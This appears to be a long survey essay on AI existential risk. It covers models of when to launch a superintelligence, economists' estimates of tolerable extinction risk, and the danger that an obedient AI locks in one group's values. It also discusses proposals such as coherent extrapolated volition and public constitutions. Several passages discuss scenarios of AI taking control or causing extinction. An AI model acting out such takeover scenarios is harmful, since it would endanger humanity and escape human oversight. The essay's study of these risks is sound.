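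Delay does have another drawback on this view, because a pandemic or nuclear war might destroy humanity before a superintelligence can help. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder weighs these background risks against the danger of launching a superintelligence too early. The example here assumes a background risk of 0.1% a year and, as before, a risk from AI that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

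If the choice is between launching superintelligence now and waiting 30 years, the person-affecting view favours launching now, since people can then expect to live 700 years rather than 668. The impersonal view clearly favours waiting, because it raises humanity's chance of survival from 50% to 95%. If people can choose any date, the best delay is 9.4 years on the person-affecting view and about 38 years on the impersonal one.

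People who hold a mixture of the two views might still agree on a compromise. The best launch date for people now alive would be in 9.4 years, with a 19% risk of extinction at launch. Waiting 20 years instead would reduce that risk to 6% but lower their life expectancy by about a tenth.

In Binder's model, safety research could also backfire when those who launch the system accept more risk than is good for humanity. Suppose humanity should accept at most a 5% risk, but a reckless company would accept 20%. If the risk is 30%, nobody launches. If researchers then publish a technique that halves the risk to 15%, the company launches, and humanity is in more danger than before.

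### What economists say about tolerable risk

The economist Charles Jones asks a similar question about growth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He considers how long a planner should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might cause extinction in any year. The answer depends heavily on how fast additional consumption loses its value as people get richer. For example, going from one meal a day to three matters much more than going from two yachts to three.

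For a simple version of the calculation, suppose people now value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. When the planner switches it off, people keep the level of consumption they have reached. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's. The three curves in the table all assign a value of 6 to a year at today's consumption, but they differ in how much value they add as consumption grows.

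| Value of a year of life | How long to run the AI | Total risk accepted | Highest one-off risk worth taking for 1,000 times today's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + ln c | 40 years | 33% | 54% |
| 7 − 1/c | 4.5 years | 4% | 14% |
| 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 2.4 years | 2% | 8% |

On the first curve, the value of consumption rises without limit, so a large enough increase in consumption could justify almost any risk. On the second curve, the value can never exceed 7. Since life is already worth 6, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of at most one in seven.

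Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion about an AI that automates all human work. They consider several ways such an AI might take control, including some in which extinction comes only much later. They find that a benevolent planner with a realistic aversion to risk might refuse to develop the AI at all if the risk of extinction cannot be reduced to zero. This result reverses only if the value of consumption can rise without limit, and even then the planner would pay a great deal to make AI safer. They conclude that the world is spending far too little on safety research.

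Bostrom's models allow more risk than this mainly because they include longer lives as well as greater wealth. Extra wealth may add almost nothing to a year for someone who is already rich, but a second healthy lifetime contains as many years as the first. If AI doubled everyone's lifespan and years did not lose value as people gained more of them, the break-even risk would be 50% on all three curves, even if consumption did not grow. Jones likewise finds that the tolerable risk rises greatly if AI reduces mortality. So two people who agree about the value of money can still disagree about how much AI risk to accept if only one of them expects AI to cure ageing.

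### Objections and replies

Unlike a patient who can refuse surgery, nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, and thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree before anyone builds a superintelligence. He admits that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. He also predicts that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. This is a guess, not a survey result, but if he is right, Bostrom's calculation may measure what is good for people by a standard they don't share.

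Kulveit objects that the calculation leaves out other things people want, such as happy children, a world that continues and a world they can understand. Bostrom's paper does discuss love for other living people. Grandparents may prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but the grandchildren may prefer an earlier one for their grandparents' sake, so Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. The wish for humanity to continue does not cancel out, because no living person wishes as strongly for humanity to end, so including it can only make the best date later.

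Defenders and critics of the paper disagree about how strong this wish is. Defenders point out that people are having fewer children and that governments do little about climate change. Critics answer that governments plan for centuries of nuclear waste storage. They also argue, correctly, that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. A modest concern for the future could change the best date a lot, as the 20-year compromise shows.

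Bostrom has replied that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, or one party in a "moral parliament" where several moral theories share power, and that its implications are worth working out. He also notes that voters and governments seem to act more as if they care about present citizens than as if they weigh all possible future generations equally. Häggström anticipated such a defence and does not accept it. In his opinion, Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish now and what he postpones, especially if policymakers might take the results literally.

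Another objection is that the simplest model ignores how deaths are distributed. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that the probability of doom could also mean the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Under the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore as acceptable as a plan that certainly kills 97% of people, about 7.8 billion, so that the other 240 million can live 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that plan monstrous. But anyone who agrees with Parfit about extinction should arguably think the 97% chance that everyone dies is worse, because it would probably leave no survivors.

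Bostrom answers that the simplest model only shows when launching raises life expectancy, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He adds that choosing people to kill may be different from letting technology progress, even if the expected number of deaths is the same, and that people who dislike unequal outcomes have a further reason to reject the second plan. These replies are reasonable but appeal to moral considerations that his models leave out. Anyone who accepts them should hesitate to judge the launch by life expectancy alone.

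The benefits might also be shared unequally. If only a tenth of humanity received the new medicine, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 77%. People who expected no benefit would have no reason to accept any risk.

Critics also say that the paper neglects other ways to live longer, such as anti-ageing research without superintelligence, or cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later). Bostrom does model a sharp fall in mortality before the launch of superintelligence, and finds that it would lengthen the best delay. If people were confident that the rate of age-related decline would soon fall by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. He has since said that progress in these fields would be a good way to make longer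 delays worthwhile, though he thinks that very few people will choose cryonics and that anti-ageing research has been slow.

Barnett welcomed the paper and would go further. He was already reluctant to make present people wait for AI's benefits, and he thinks such a delay would probably do grave harm. He rejects any theory on which everyone now alive counts for almost nothing beside 10²³ possible future people. One reader replied that failing to help people is not the same as harming them. Barnett answered that someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head harms the patient, and so does a government that forcibly delays a cure. The comparison works only if the operation endangers nobody else. Barnett says his case for going faster depends largely on the risk from AI being low.

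### The price of a year or two

Häggström feared that Amodei would treat Bostrom's paper as another reason to rush. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for the industry to slow down to gain an extra year or two. Bostrom's calculation can show what such a delay would have to achieve.

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year and 124 million in two years. A successful superintelligence might have saved many of them. The yearly deaths are about 0.8% of the population, less than a third of the 2.5% that Bostrom's model assumes. The model spreads deaths evenly over time to match an average of 40 remaining years of life, but most people are not yet old and will die decades from now. It therefore exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. The error shrinks for longer delays because the people now alive grow older.

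Suppose launching on the original schedule would carry a 20% risk of extinction. The table shows how much a two-year delay would have to reduce that risk to be worthwhile, assuming no discounting and no change in quality of life.

| Standard | Cost of waiting two years | Smallest reduction in risk that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive, with the model's death rate | 390 million deaths | 4.0 percentage points |
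| People now alive, with the actual death rate | 124 million deaths | 1.1 percentage points |
| Future people too, with a background risk of 0.1% a year | 0.2% chance of extinction from other causes | 0.2 percentage points |

If safety research reduced the risk by 10% a year, a two-year delay would lower it from 20% to 16.2%. At the model's death rate, the delay would shorten the average person's life expectancy of 1,120 years by about two years. At the actual death rate, it would add about 37 years. The delay would be well worth it on the impersonal view, and even someone who cares only about people now alive could support it if it really produced that much progress.

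If a two-year delay reduced the risk by only half a percentage point, people who take the impersonal view should still want it, while people who count only the living should not. Bostrom's advice to slow down once the system is built suggests that the timing of a delay could determine how much it reduces the risk, and so whether the two groups disagree. Two years spent testing a finished system might reduce the risk a great deal, but two years spent before anyone knows what the system will look like might achieve very little.

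## An obedient AI that carries out one group's values

An aligned superintelligence does what the people who control it want. In Bostrom's calculation, a successful launch gives everyone a long and healthy life, but the people in control may want something else. Even if the AI never misunderstands its owners or rebels against them, everyone else has to live in whatever world the owners choose.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024), by Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, presents this as an existential risk in its own right:

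1. People who broadly agree about what is good in today's world may, with much more power, want outcomes that one another would consider catastrophic. *Claim about people's values.*
2. AI may empower some people or groups to bring about futures closer to what they want. *Forecast.*
3. Those futures may therefore be catastrophic by the values of most other people.

For example, a utilitarian and a Christian might both work to reduce poverty. But with far more power, the utilitarian might replace humans with efficient pleasure-producing systems that know nothing about the real world, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each could see the other's future as a radical loss. Like gradual disempowerment, this danger falls outside Carlsmith's six premises, and the AI's owners would say that everything had gone very well.

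### Agreement in ordinary cases, conflict at the extremes

In a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander explains how people could agree for years without noticing that they want different things. He begins with the statistical fact that two measures can be closely correlated and still have different top scorers. For example, people with a strong grip usually have strong arms, but the person with the strongest grip is rarely the person with the strongest arms.

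Happiness works the same way. Scandinavian countries come out happiest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask how much positive emotion people feel, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is. Children learn the word "happy" from easy cases where all three definitions agree, such as a millionaire with a loving family, who is happy, and a prisoner in chronic pain, who isn't. Two people can therefore agree on almost every question about happiness and still disagree about whether Finns are happier than Costa Ricans.

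Alexander thinks we learn morality from easy cases too. Under nearly every moral system, charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong, partly because we wouldn't find a system plausible otherwise. He compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco area. It doesn't matter which line you take between Balboa Park and West Oakland, because they all follow the same route. Further on, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

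Suppose a utilitarian judges a world only by how much happiness it contains, and a Christian only by how much love and worship of God it contains. The scores are illustrative.

| Option | Happiness (the utilitarian's score) | Worship (the Christian's score) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a poor country in famine | 1 | 2 |
| Send food | 4 | 4 |
| Send food and build clinics | 6 | 5 |
| Turn the galaxy into pleasure machines | 1,000 | 0 |
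| Turn the galaxy into an austere monastery | 0 | 1,000 |

Both judges prefer the clinics to the food and the food to the famine, because healthy, well-fed people are happier and freer to practise their religion. But they rank the last two options in opposite orders, and each thinks the other's favourite world is worse than the famine. Anyone who watched them work in a relief agency would miss this disagreement and conclude that they had the same values.

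But opposite rankings do not always mean catastrophe. Suppose one judge gives happiness 60% of the weight and worship 40%, and a second judge does the reverse. They disagree about which galaxy is better, but each scores the preferred one at 600 and the other at 400. With the wrong person in charge, each judge loses a third of the possible value. That is a serious loss, but if we take the preferred galaxy as the baseline, it is below even the lower of Greaves's two thresholds for an existential catastrophe. So the argument from variance works only if people place very little value on what others would maximise, not merely if they rank futures differently.

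A third judge might multiply the two scores, because happiness without God and worship without happiness both seem empty, and so give both galaxies zero. Alexander describes his own intuitions in roughly this way. He wants to follow every moral theory at once, and once the theories diverge, any outcome they lead to seems repugnant to him. If many people are like this, a future that takes any one moral theory to its limit will have few supporters, even among people who thought they believed it.

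One of Alexander's readers concludes, conservatively, that we should keep to actions that several moral systems approve of. Another replies that this is good advice for people without the power to remake the world, and that no one has had that power so far. Someone with that power would have to choose, although they could try to make a world like the best parts of the present one, only more so.

### Are other people paperclip maximisers?

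Yudkowsky argued that a future without one important component of human value, such as boredom or contact with reality, could be almost worthless. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would endorse the futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless, including ones full of bliss inside experience machines. If these friends would still endorse such futures after reflection, they are effectively paperclip maximisers by Yudkowsky's standards.

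The general worry is that two goals may go together among the options people normally have, but when something searches a vastly larger set for the option that scores highest on one goal, that option may score badly on the other. The same reasoning applies to people. Carlsmith asks why utilitarians wouldn't split into factions, each with a slightly different idea of perfect pleasure and each regarding the others' galaxies as waste. Classical utilitarians have a great deal in common with those who care only about preventing suffering, yet the first group's ideal is a universe full of bliss and the second's may be an empty one. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, so Bob and Sally could have the same kind of values and still want different people to benefit.

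The main counterargument, according to AI Impacts, is that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Even if people in every culture share much of their everyday morality, that agreement covers familiar situations, where different moral views give similar answers, and people could still disagree about unfamiliar ones.

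Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than a paperclip-maximizing AI would, partly because they wouldn't kill everyone. He doesn't hold the extreme version of the worry about other people's values, which is absurd because you would have to distrust everyone else and even your future self, since reading another book could change your values. He also thinks much of the trouble comes from the scenario itself, which gives one agent complete power and has it pursue a single goal as hard as possible. Humans have never had identical values, and they live together partly because laws, rivals and elections keep anyone from gaining complete power.

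A commenter on the essay objects that if people with different values were a threat merely by having power, population growth would be bad for each of us, which seems false. More people also means more trade and inventions. This is a good objection to fearing strangers in general, but it relies on many people having roughly equal power. The argument from variance concerns a group that has a superintelligence and no equals.

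### Coherent extrapolated volition

One remedy is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky (2004) first set out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, and then act where those wishes agree.

Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond that is actually in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for box A, but his *volition* is for box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people, when in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become less hateful. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the murder, it isn't part of Fred's volition.

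Predicting such wishes can go wrong in several ways. What Fred would want may depend on chance events (Yudkowsky calls this spread), or his wishes may contradict each other (muddle). They may also be so distant from today's Fred that he could not understand them even with an explanation. Yudkowsky wants the AI to be much more willing to prevent things than to do things based on such uncertain predictions. If there is an 80% chance that our far wiser selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot grasp, that may be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with them.

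Under the proposal, a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%, so it is not majority rule. Yudkowsky had second thoughts about fixing such rules in advance, because if a system requires compromise on everything, people can get rid of the requirement only by compromising. He decided that the extrapolation should be a starting point, used first to find out what process people would want in its place, and that process might be nothing like the original.

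In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that the AI should leave a question open where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, and that if the wishes were too chaotic everywhere, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. His later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example of people who all want to avoid becoming paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent them from becoming paperclips and not interfere with the toppings. If it found no agreement even about the paperclips, he would suspect that the programmers had made a mistake in defining people's wishes. He warns them against simply trying new definitions until one gives an acceptable answer, because that definition would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

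People can easily be left to choose their own pizza toppings because one person's choice doesn't affect another's, but how one group uses a galaxy does affect others. If reflection didn't change the values of the utilitarian or the Christian, they would agree on preventing extinction, and perhaps on protecting each from conquest by the other, but not on what to build. An AI that did only what they agreed on would be much better than one that served either of them alone, though it would leave most of the original dispute unsettled.

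### Whose wishes count

Yudkowsky would have the AI extrapolate the wishes of all living humans. He chooses this group because it is an obvious one to agree on when people would otherwise each argue for a group that suited them, and he doesn't claim it is morally special. He would include young children and remote tribes who have never heard of AI, because they will have to live with the result and ignoring the powerless would be unfair. He would leave out dead people and nonhuman animals, but the AI would still protect animals if living people would, on reflection, care about them. He expects that even a small minority with strong feelings could prevent harm to animals, since few people would gain much from it once a superintelligence had met their needs.

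This works less well if the majority is cruel. For example, 90% of people might enjoy owning artificial minds as slaves, even after ideal reflection. Yudkowsky suggests a check in which the AI also works out what the people who contributed to the project would want, and they can accept or reject humanity's plan but not amend it. If they reject it, the AI works out a new plan, leaving out the parts of anyone's wishes that would ignore other people's welfare if given unchecked power. If they reject that plan too, the AI shuts down. The check could prevent an atrocity, but it also gives the people who built the AI a veto, so everyone else has to trust their consciences.

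Bargaining creates another problem. One way to combine people's wishes is a "parliament", in which participants trade concessions and can save their influence for the questions they care about most. They need to know what happens if they fail to agree, and in one version the system then picks a participant at random to be dictator. Thomas Cederborg noticed that this rewards the worst people. If 99% of participants would make a heaven worth +1 to everyone, and 1% sincerely want a hell worth −100 to everyone else, the random choice has an expected value for the majority of 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01. That is worse than an empty universe, so the majority would do better to give the 1% nearly everything in return for a promise of no hell. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out the random dictator as a fallback, and says that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't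 fit to build the system.

### Principles that people with different values can accept

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) starts from politics instead of psychology. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, thinks the main task is to find fair principles that people would endorse on reflection even though their moral beliefs differ, rather than to discover the true morality and put it into machines.

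He doesn't think an AI could avoid the task by learning from human behaviour. Someone would have to decide whose behaviour it should study, and whether to leave out sociopaths and fanatics. If it learned from a moral expert, someone would have to choose the expert. People can also be mistaken, so even a perfect record of what they do and believe would not show what an AI ought to do.

The political philosopher John Rawls tested fairness by asking what rules people would choose if they did not know who they would turn out to be. Yudkowsky similarly says that he will delete your name from any advice you give him before reading it, so you can't tell him to hand you the world and have to recommend a general policy. Someone who didn't know whether they would be the utilitarian or the Christian would probably forbid either from taking the whole galaxy.

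Such principles are easiest to find when they are modest. The utilitarian and the Christian might both accept that nobody may kill others or force them to worship. That would rule out many terrible futures but leave largely open what to do with the rest of the universe. Gabriel similarly distinguishes minimalist alignment, which ties AI to some plausible set of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from maximalist alignment, which aims at the best set. He thinks we may eventually need more than the minimum, because a safe AI could still be far from what we truly want.

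The strictest believers may reject even the modest principles. A person who thinks that everyone outside the faith faces eternal torment has a reason to override religious freedom, and a strict utilitarian has a reason to override any right that reduces total happiness. Such people will accept fair terms when they are not strong enough to win, but an obedient superintelligence could give one side that strength.

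### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried a small version of collective choice in 2023. They used Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles and the model learns to judge its own answers by them. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes how they asked about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and region, to help pick rules for a chatbot. Participants voted on proposed rules or added their own on Polis, an online platform for public deliberation.

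*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports the full experiment. After the vote, four researchers from the two organisations turned the public's statements into principles, and the team trained a model on them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says this model performed as well as, or even better than, the one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and takes this as a sign that more democratic alignment is possible. It also warns that the process is a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants choose would govern everyone. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) finds a similar fault in the more common practice of pooling ratings from paid workers, because pooling can hide differences between the raters.

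The experiment shows that a company can train a working model on rules that outsiders chose, but it gives little evidence about how well the model obeyed them. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any specific principle. The researchers who grouped and reworded the public's statements also had some influence over the outcome, and the participants were all Americans, who make up only about 4% of humanity.

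For the argument from variance, the larger limitation is that people were voting on rules for a chatbot, where different moral systems still agree. A utilitarian and a Christian could easily agree that a chatbot should be honest and polite. A vote on what to do with the galaxy would be a much harder test. Anthropic called the work very preliminary.

### Dividing the universe

If people can't agree on one future, perhaps each group could have its own part of the universe. If an AI could reach a hundred billion galaxies, dividing them equally would give each of the 8 billion people now alive about twelve. Anyone who mainly wants a long life among friends and family would have more than they could ever use.

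People who want as much as possible of one thing gain less from sharing. If the utilitarian and the Christian each take half of the galaxy in the table, each scores the result at 500. Tossing a coin for the whole galaxy would give each an even chance of 1,000 or nothing, which also averages 500. Sharing removes the gamble and the need to fight, but it has no other benefit for them. They would do better if they could find a use of resources that both value. If joyful worshippers produced 80% as much happiness as the pleasure machines and 80% as much worship as the monastery, a galaxy full of them would be worth 800 to each.

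Such combinations do not remove every conflict. Grace gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Making everything a red cube could in principle satisfy both, but if each project might fail for lack of energy, the two people would still compete for energy.

People also care about what happens in other people's shares. Someone who hates slavery won't accept it just because it happens a galaxy away, and a person with a whole galaxy could create a great many victims. Yudkowsky considered giving each individual their own wish and rejected it as a starting point, partly because a baby's present wishes do not include growing up. A system that granted those wishes literally might turn babies into something that never became human. He also thought the choice would be hard to reverse, since a collective decision can later hand power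 to individuals, but separate individuals would have no way to redesign the rules between them.

Even a fair division may not last. In a talk about the period after AI can do all human work, Carlsmith worries that good values may be at a disadvantage against "locust-like" values, meaning the pursuit of growth and power for their own sake. Suppose a group with locust-like values starts with 1% of all resources and increases its holdings by 2% a year, while everyone else spends more on art and happiness and increases theirs by 1%. If nothing else limits growth, the group will hold more than 99% of everything after a thousand years. To prevent this, someone would have to enforce limits on expansion, and the enforcer would need more power than any group it restrained.

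### Value lock-in and reversible choices

Values become locked in when the people who hold them can keep them in force permanently. Until now, even the worst tyrants have died, and their successors have often changed course. An obedient superintelligence need not age, and it could keep enforcing its founder's instructions as long as it had power. A mistake about values that would once have lasted a generation could then become permanent.

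Yudkowsky imagines the ancient Greeks building a superintelligence and telling it to arrange glorious deaths in battle. He also imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Many of them would have been horrified that the federal government had abolished slavery everywhere, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. If Bostrom is right that we are probably making grave moral mistakes too, we shouldn't want our own opinions to stay in force forever either.

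Keeping choices reversible is therefore attractive even to people who are confident in their values. But a rule against lock-in only helps if it lasts. If repeal takes only a majority, the first majority that wants to make its values permanent will repeal the rule. Making repeal impossible would prevent this, but it would also make one value, openness to change, permanent. That still seems much better, because people would remain free to correct most other mistakes. A devout believer who is certain what God wants may disagree, and see endless openness as a permanent risk of falling into sin.

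Checking the AI's plan before it acts can also cause lock-in. If the ancient Greeks had built a system to extrapolate their wishes, they might have looked at its plan, seen no glorious deaths, and cancelled it. If they had refused to look, an uncaught programming error might have turned them into paperclips. Yudkowsky's compromise is a "Last Judge", one tolerant person who sees the plan and can only approve or reject it. This limits the programmers' temptation to adjust the result until it suits them, but a good plan would still be rejected if a person of the judge's time could not bear to approve it.

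### "Aligned to whom?"

All these remedies assume that someone can give an AI chosen goals. In *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody can, so the question of whose goals to choose is moot for now. They add that hardly anyone, whatever their religion or politics, thinks destroying all life on Earth would be good. They would love to face the problem of choosing an AI's values, because that would mean the more urgent problem of giving it chosen goals had been solved. In 2004 Yudkowsky gave a similar answer to people who asked what would happen if al-Qaeda programmed an AI. He said that it would cover the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, that an AI trained on smiling faces by well-meaning researchers would produce tiny smiles, and that everyone would die in both cases.

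Yudkowsky and Soares also think the question is dangerous, because it makes superintelligence sound like a prize. They call superintelligence "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp". If leaders believe that whoever builds it first will decide the future, they will race to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares advise leaders to agree on a ban first, without trying to settle what they would do with a safe superintelligence.

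Critics can answer that by the time someone learns to give an AI chosen goals, it may be too late to ask whose goals it should have. Whoever owns the computers and commands the army then will choose, and will have little reason to share the choice. A less capable AI that mostly obeys could already help a company or government gain that position. Gabriel gives another reason not to wait, because he doubts what he calls the simple thesis, that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load any values they like afterwards. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect as much reward as it can, resembles utilitarianism and may be much harder to use for a morality based on rights. Engineers could therefore narrow the choice of values before anyone has discussed it.

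An early agreement about values might also reduce the danger of a race. Suppose two rival groups each believe that a superintelligence built now has a 50% chance of killing everyone. Each values a future under its own control at 100, a future under its rival's control at 10, and extinction at 0. A group's expected value is then 5 if it lets its rival build first and 50 if it builds first itself. It would rather build first even if hurrying raised the risk of extinction to 90%, because its expected value would still be 10.

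Now suppose both groups have made a binding promise to share control, and each values the shared future at 80. Letting the rival build is worth 40, while rushing at 90% risk is worth only 8, so neither has a reason to rush. If they can wait together until the risk has fallen to 10%, the expected value for each rises to 72. In this example, disagreement about values changes the forecast because it makes people willing to take risks they would otherwise refuse.

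Yudkowsky's own account of coherent extrapolated volition supports this point. He says one purpose of the idea is to give people something they can agree on now about an AI that others will build later, with commitments and checks to hold the builders to it. People have less to fight over when they don't yet know what the AI would decide. But the builders' promise has to be believable, because a group that suspected its rival of planning to break it would start racing again. A ban on both groups would not depend on either keeping a promise about how to use a superintelligence, though they would still have to trust each other not to build one in secret, or trust inspectors to detect it.

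## A future most people would like that falls far short of the best

Suppose the argument over whose values an AI should serve ends well, and a superintelligence gives nearly everyone what they want. A hundred billion people live wherever they prefer, on Earth or in space, and all are wonderfully happy. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Wars have ended, nature has recovered, animals and artificial minds suffer very little, and science keeps advancing. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) calls this world common-sense utopia.

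Most people would be delighted to live in this future. But Moorhouse and the philosopher MacAskill think it might have only a tiny fraction of the value that humanity could have achieved.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill treats the value of the future as the product of two factors. *Surviving* is the probability that humanity gets through this century without a near-total loss of value, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment. *Flourishing* is how good the future will be on average if humanity gets through, as a percentage of the best feasible future. In an example he says is close to his own view, Surviving is above 80% and Flourishing is below 10%. The table uses exactly 80% and 10%, and assumes a lost future has no value.

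| Change | Surviving | Flourishing | Expected value | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 8% | – |
| One more point of Surviving | 81% | 10% | 8.1% | 0.1 |
| One more point of Flourishing | 80% | 11% | 8.8% | 0.8 |
| Certain survival | 100% | 10% | 10% | 2 |
| Flourishing up by a quarter | 80% | 12.5% | 10% | 2 |
| Perfect Flourishing | 80% | 100% | 80% | 72 |

Raising Flourishing by one percentage point does eight times as much good as raising Surviving by one point. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% does as much good as removing every risk to survival, and raising it to 100% does 36 times as much.

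These ratios depend on the 10% figure for Flourishing, which combines a forecast with a value judgement. Someone who shares MacAskill's forecast but thinks the likely futures are nearly as good as a future can be might put Flourishing at 90%. Making survival certain would then add 18 points, while perfecting Flourishing would add only 8. MacAskill's own figure was below 1% in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, later rose to nearly 10%, and is now between 5% and 10%. At 5%, perfecting Flourishing would add 76 times as much value as making survival certain.

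Nobody can perfect either factor, and one may be much harder to improve by a point than the other. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his view, and claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority. On his numbers, work on survival is still the better choice if gaining a point of survival takes less than an eighth as much effort as gaining a point of the other factor.

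### How a contented society could lose most of the value

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a future *mostly great* if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one. They argue that few futures are mostly great unless people deliberately aim for what is best, because a society can make an enormous moral mistake without anyone in it complaining. Their examples include:

- *Size.* Humanity might be able to reach about 20 billion galaxies. If twice as many happy people are twice as good, a splendid civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. But if a life adds value only when it is better than some minimum standard, filling the galaxies with mildly happy minds could be worse than leaving them empty.
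- *Well-being.* A civilisation that can design minds from scratch might have to choose between blissful minds with no friends or knowledge and accomplished minds that feel less pleasure. Whichever it chose, either hedonists or their critics would see a colossal waste.
- *Space.* If galaxies belong to whoever arrives first, a few aggressive settlers may take most of them. Some environmentalists would leave them all untouched, which other people would consider the greatest waste of all.
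- *Forbidden goods.* A liberal society might ban the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural, much as most countries ban most recreational drugs.

One explanation for this fragility is that value is a product of several factors, which Yudkowsky's argument about human values also required. The simplest model that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe multiplies five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future scores about 0.03, and only one in a thousand scores above 0.48. If we averaged the factors instead, the average future would score 0.5.

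The model's result also depends on assuming that the five factors are independent, but a society that thinks carefully about animals will probably think carefully about digital minds too. If all five factors always had the same value, the average product would be about 0.17. So the model shows how the target could be narrow, but gives little reason to think it is.

A better reason is that past societies accepted slavery and other terrible practices, and often even the victims did not see that these were wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with very different outlooks believe a moral catastrophe is happening now. Opponents of abortion point to the more than 70 million abortions a year, while cosmopolitans, who care equally about people everywhere, point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. If even one of these groups is right, most people are overlooking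 a moral catastrophe.

### A coin toss between the best future and extinction

We need a way to measure value before we can say that common-sense utopia has less than half of what was possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse use gambles. On their measure, a future is worth less than half as much as the best one if having it for certain would be worse than a coin toss between the best future and extinction.

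Put this way, the claim is much harder to believe. Few people guaranteed a common-sense utopia would want to trade it for the coin toss, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper with a similar outlook, accepts that from a common-sense perspective this utopia seems to have at least a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future. So judged by what nearly everyone now wants, common-sense utopia is a great success.

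MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that turning this judgement into a plausible theory is surprisingly difficult. On a *linear* view, twice as much of a good thing is always twice as good, so a utopia around one star has negligible value compared with one that spans billions of galaxies. We can avoid this by setting an upper limit on how good a future can be, low enough that a common-sense utopia reaches at least half of it. But then we have to decide how to count bad things.

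If we score good and bad things separately, a tiny proportion of suffering can greatly reduce the value of a vast civilisation. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star scores 50 out of 100, and an equal amount of suffering scores −50. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars that devoted all but one part in 10²² of its resources to good things would still contain one star's worth of suffering. Its good things would score just under 100 and its suffering −50, so its total would be just under 50, no better than the utopia around one star.

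Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit instead gives a different odd result. A universe with a million galaxies of torment, and just enough good elsewhere to balance it, scores zero. Adding a common-sense utopia around a single star raises the score to 50, so this universe counts as a mostly great future.

These results count against the theories, but someone can reasonably refuse the coin toss without having a theory about a million galaxies of torment. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider only theories that can rank any two gambles, though they accept that a reasonable moral view might not rank every pair. Many people may have no opinion on whether a small chance of filling the galaxies with unimaginable bliss is better than a guaranteed utopia at home. For them, it is neither true nor false that the utopia loses most of the value that was possible.

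It is also unclear what people should conclude if they don't know which theory is right. One example in *Better Futures* divides a person's confidence equally among three theories. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best future on a linear theory, and 0.8 on each of two theories with an upper limit. If the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three theories, the utopia is worth about 0.53 on average. MacAskill and Moorhouse think more plausible ways of comparing the theories give the linear one more influence, because it implies that more is at stake, but they draw no firm conclusion. The same problem of choosing a scale arose when averaging Metzinger's kind of theory with a more hopeful one.

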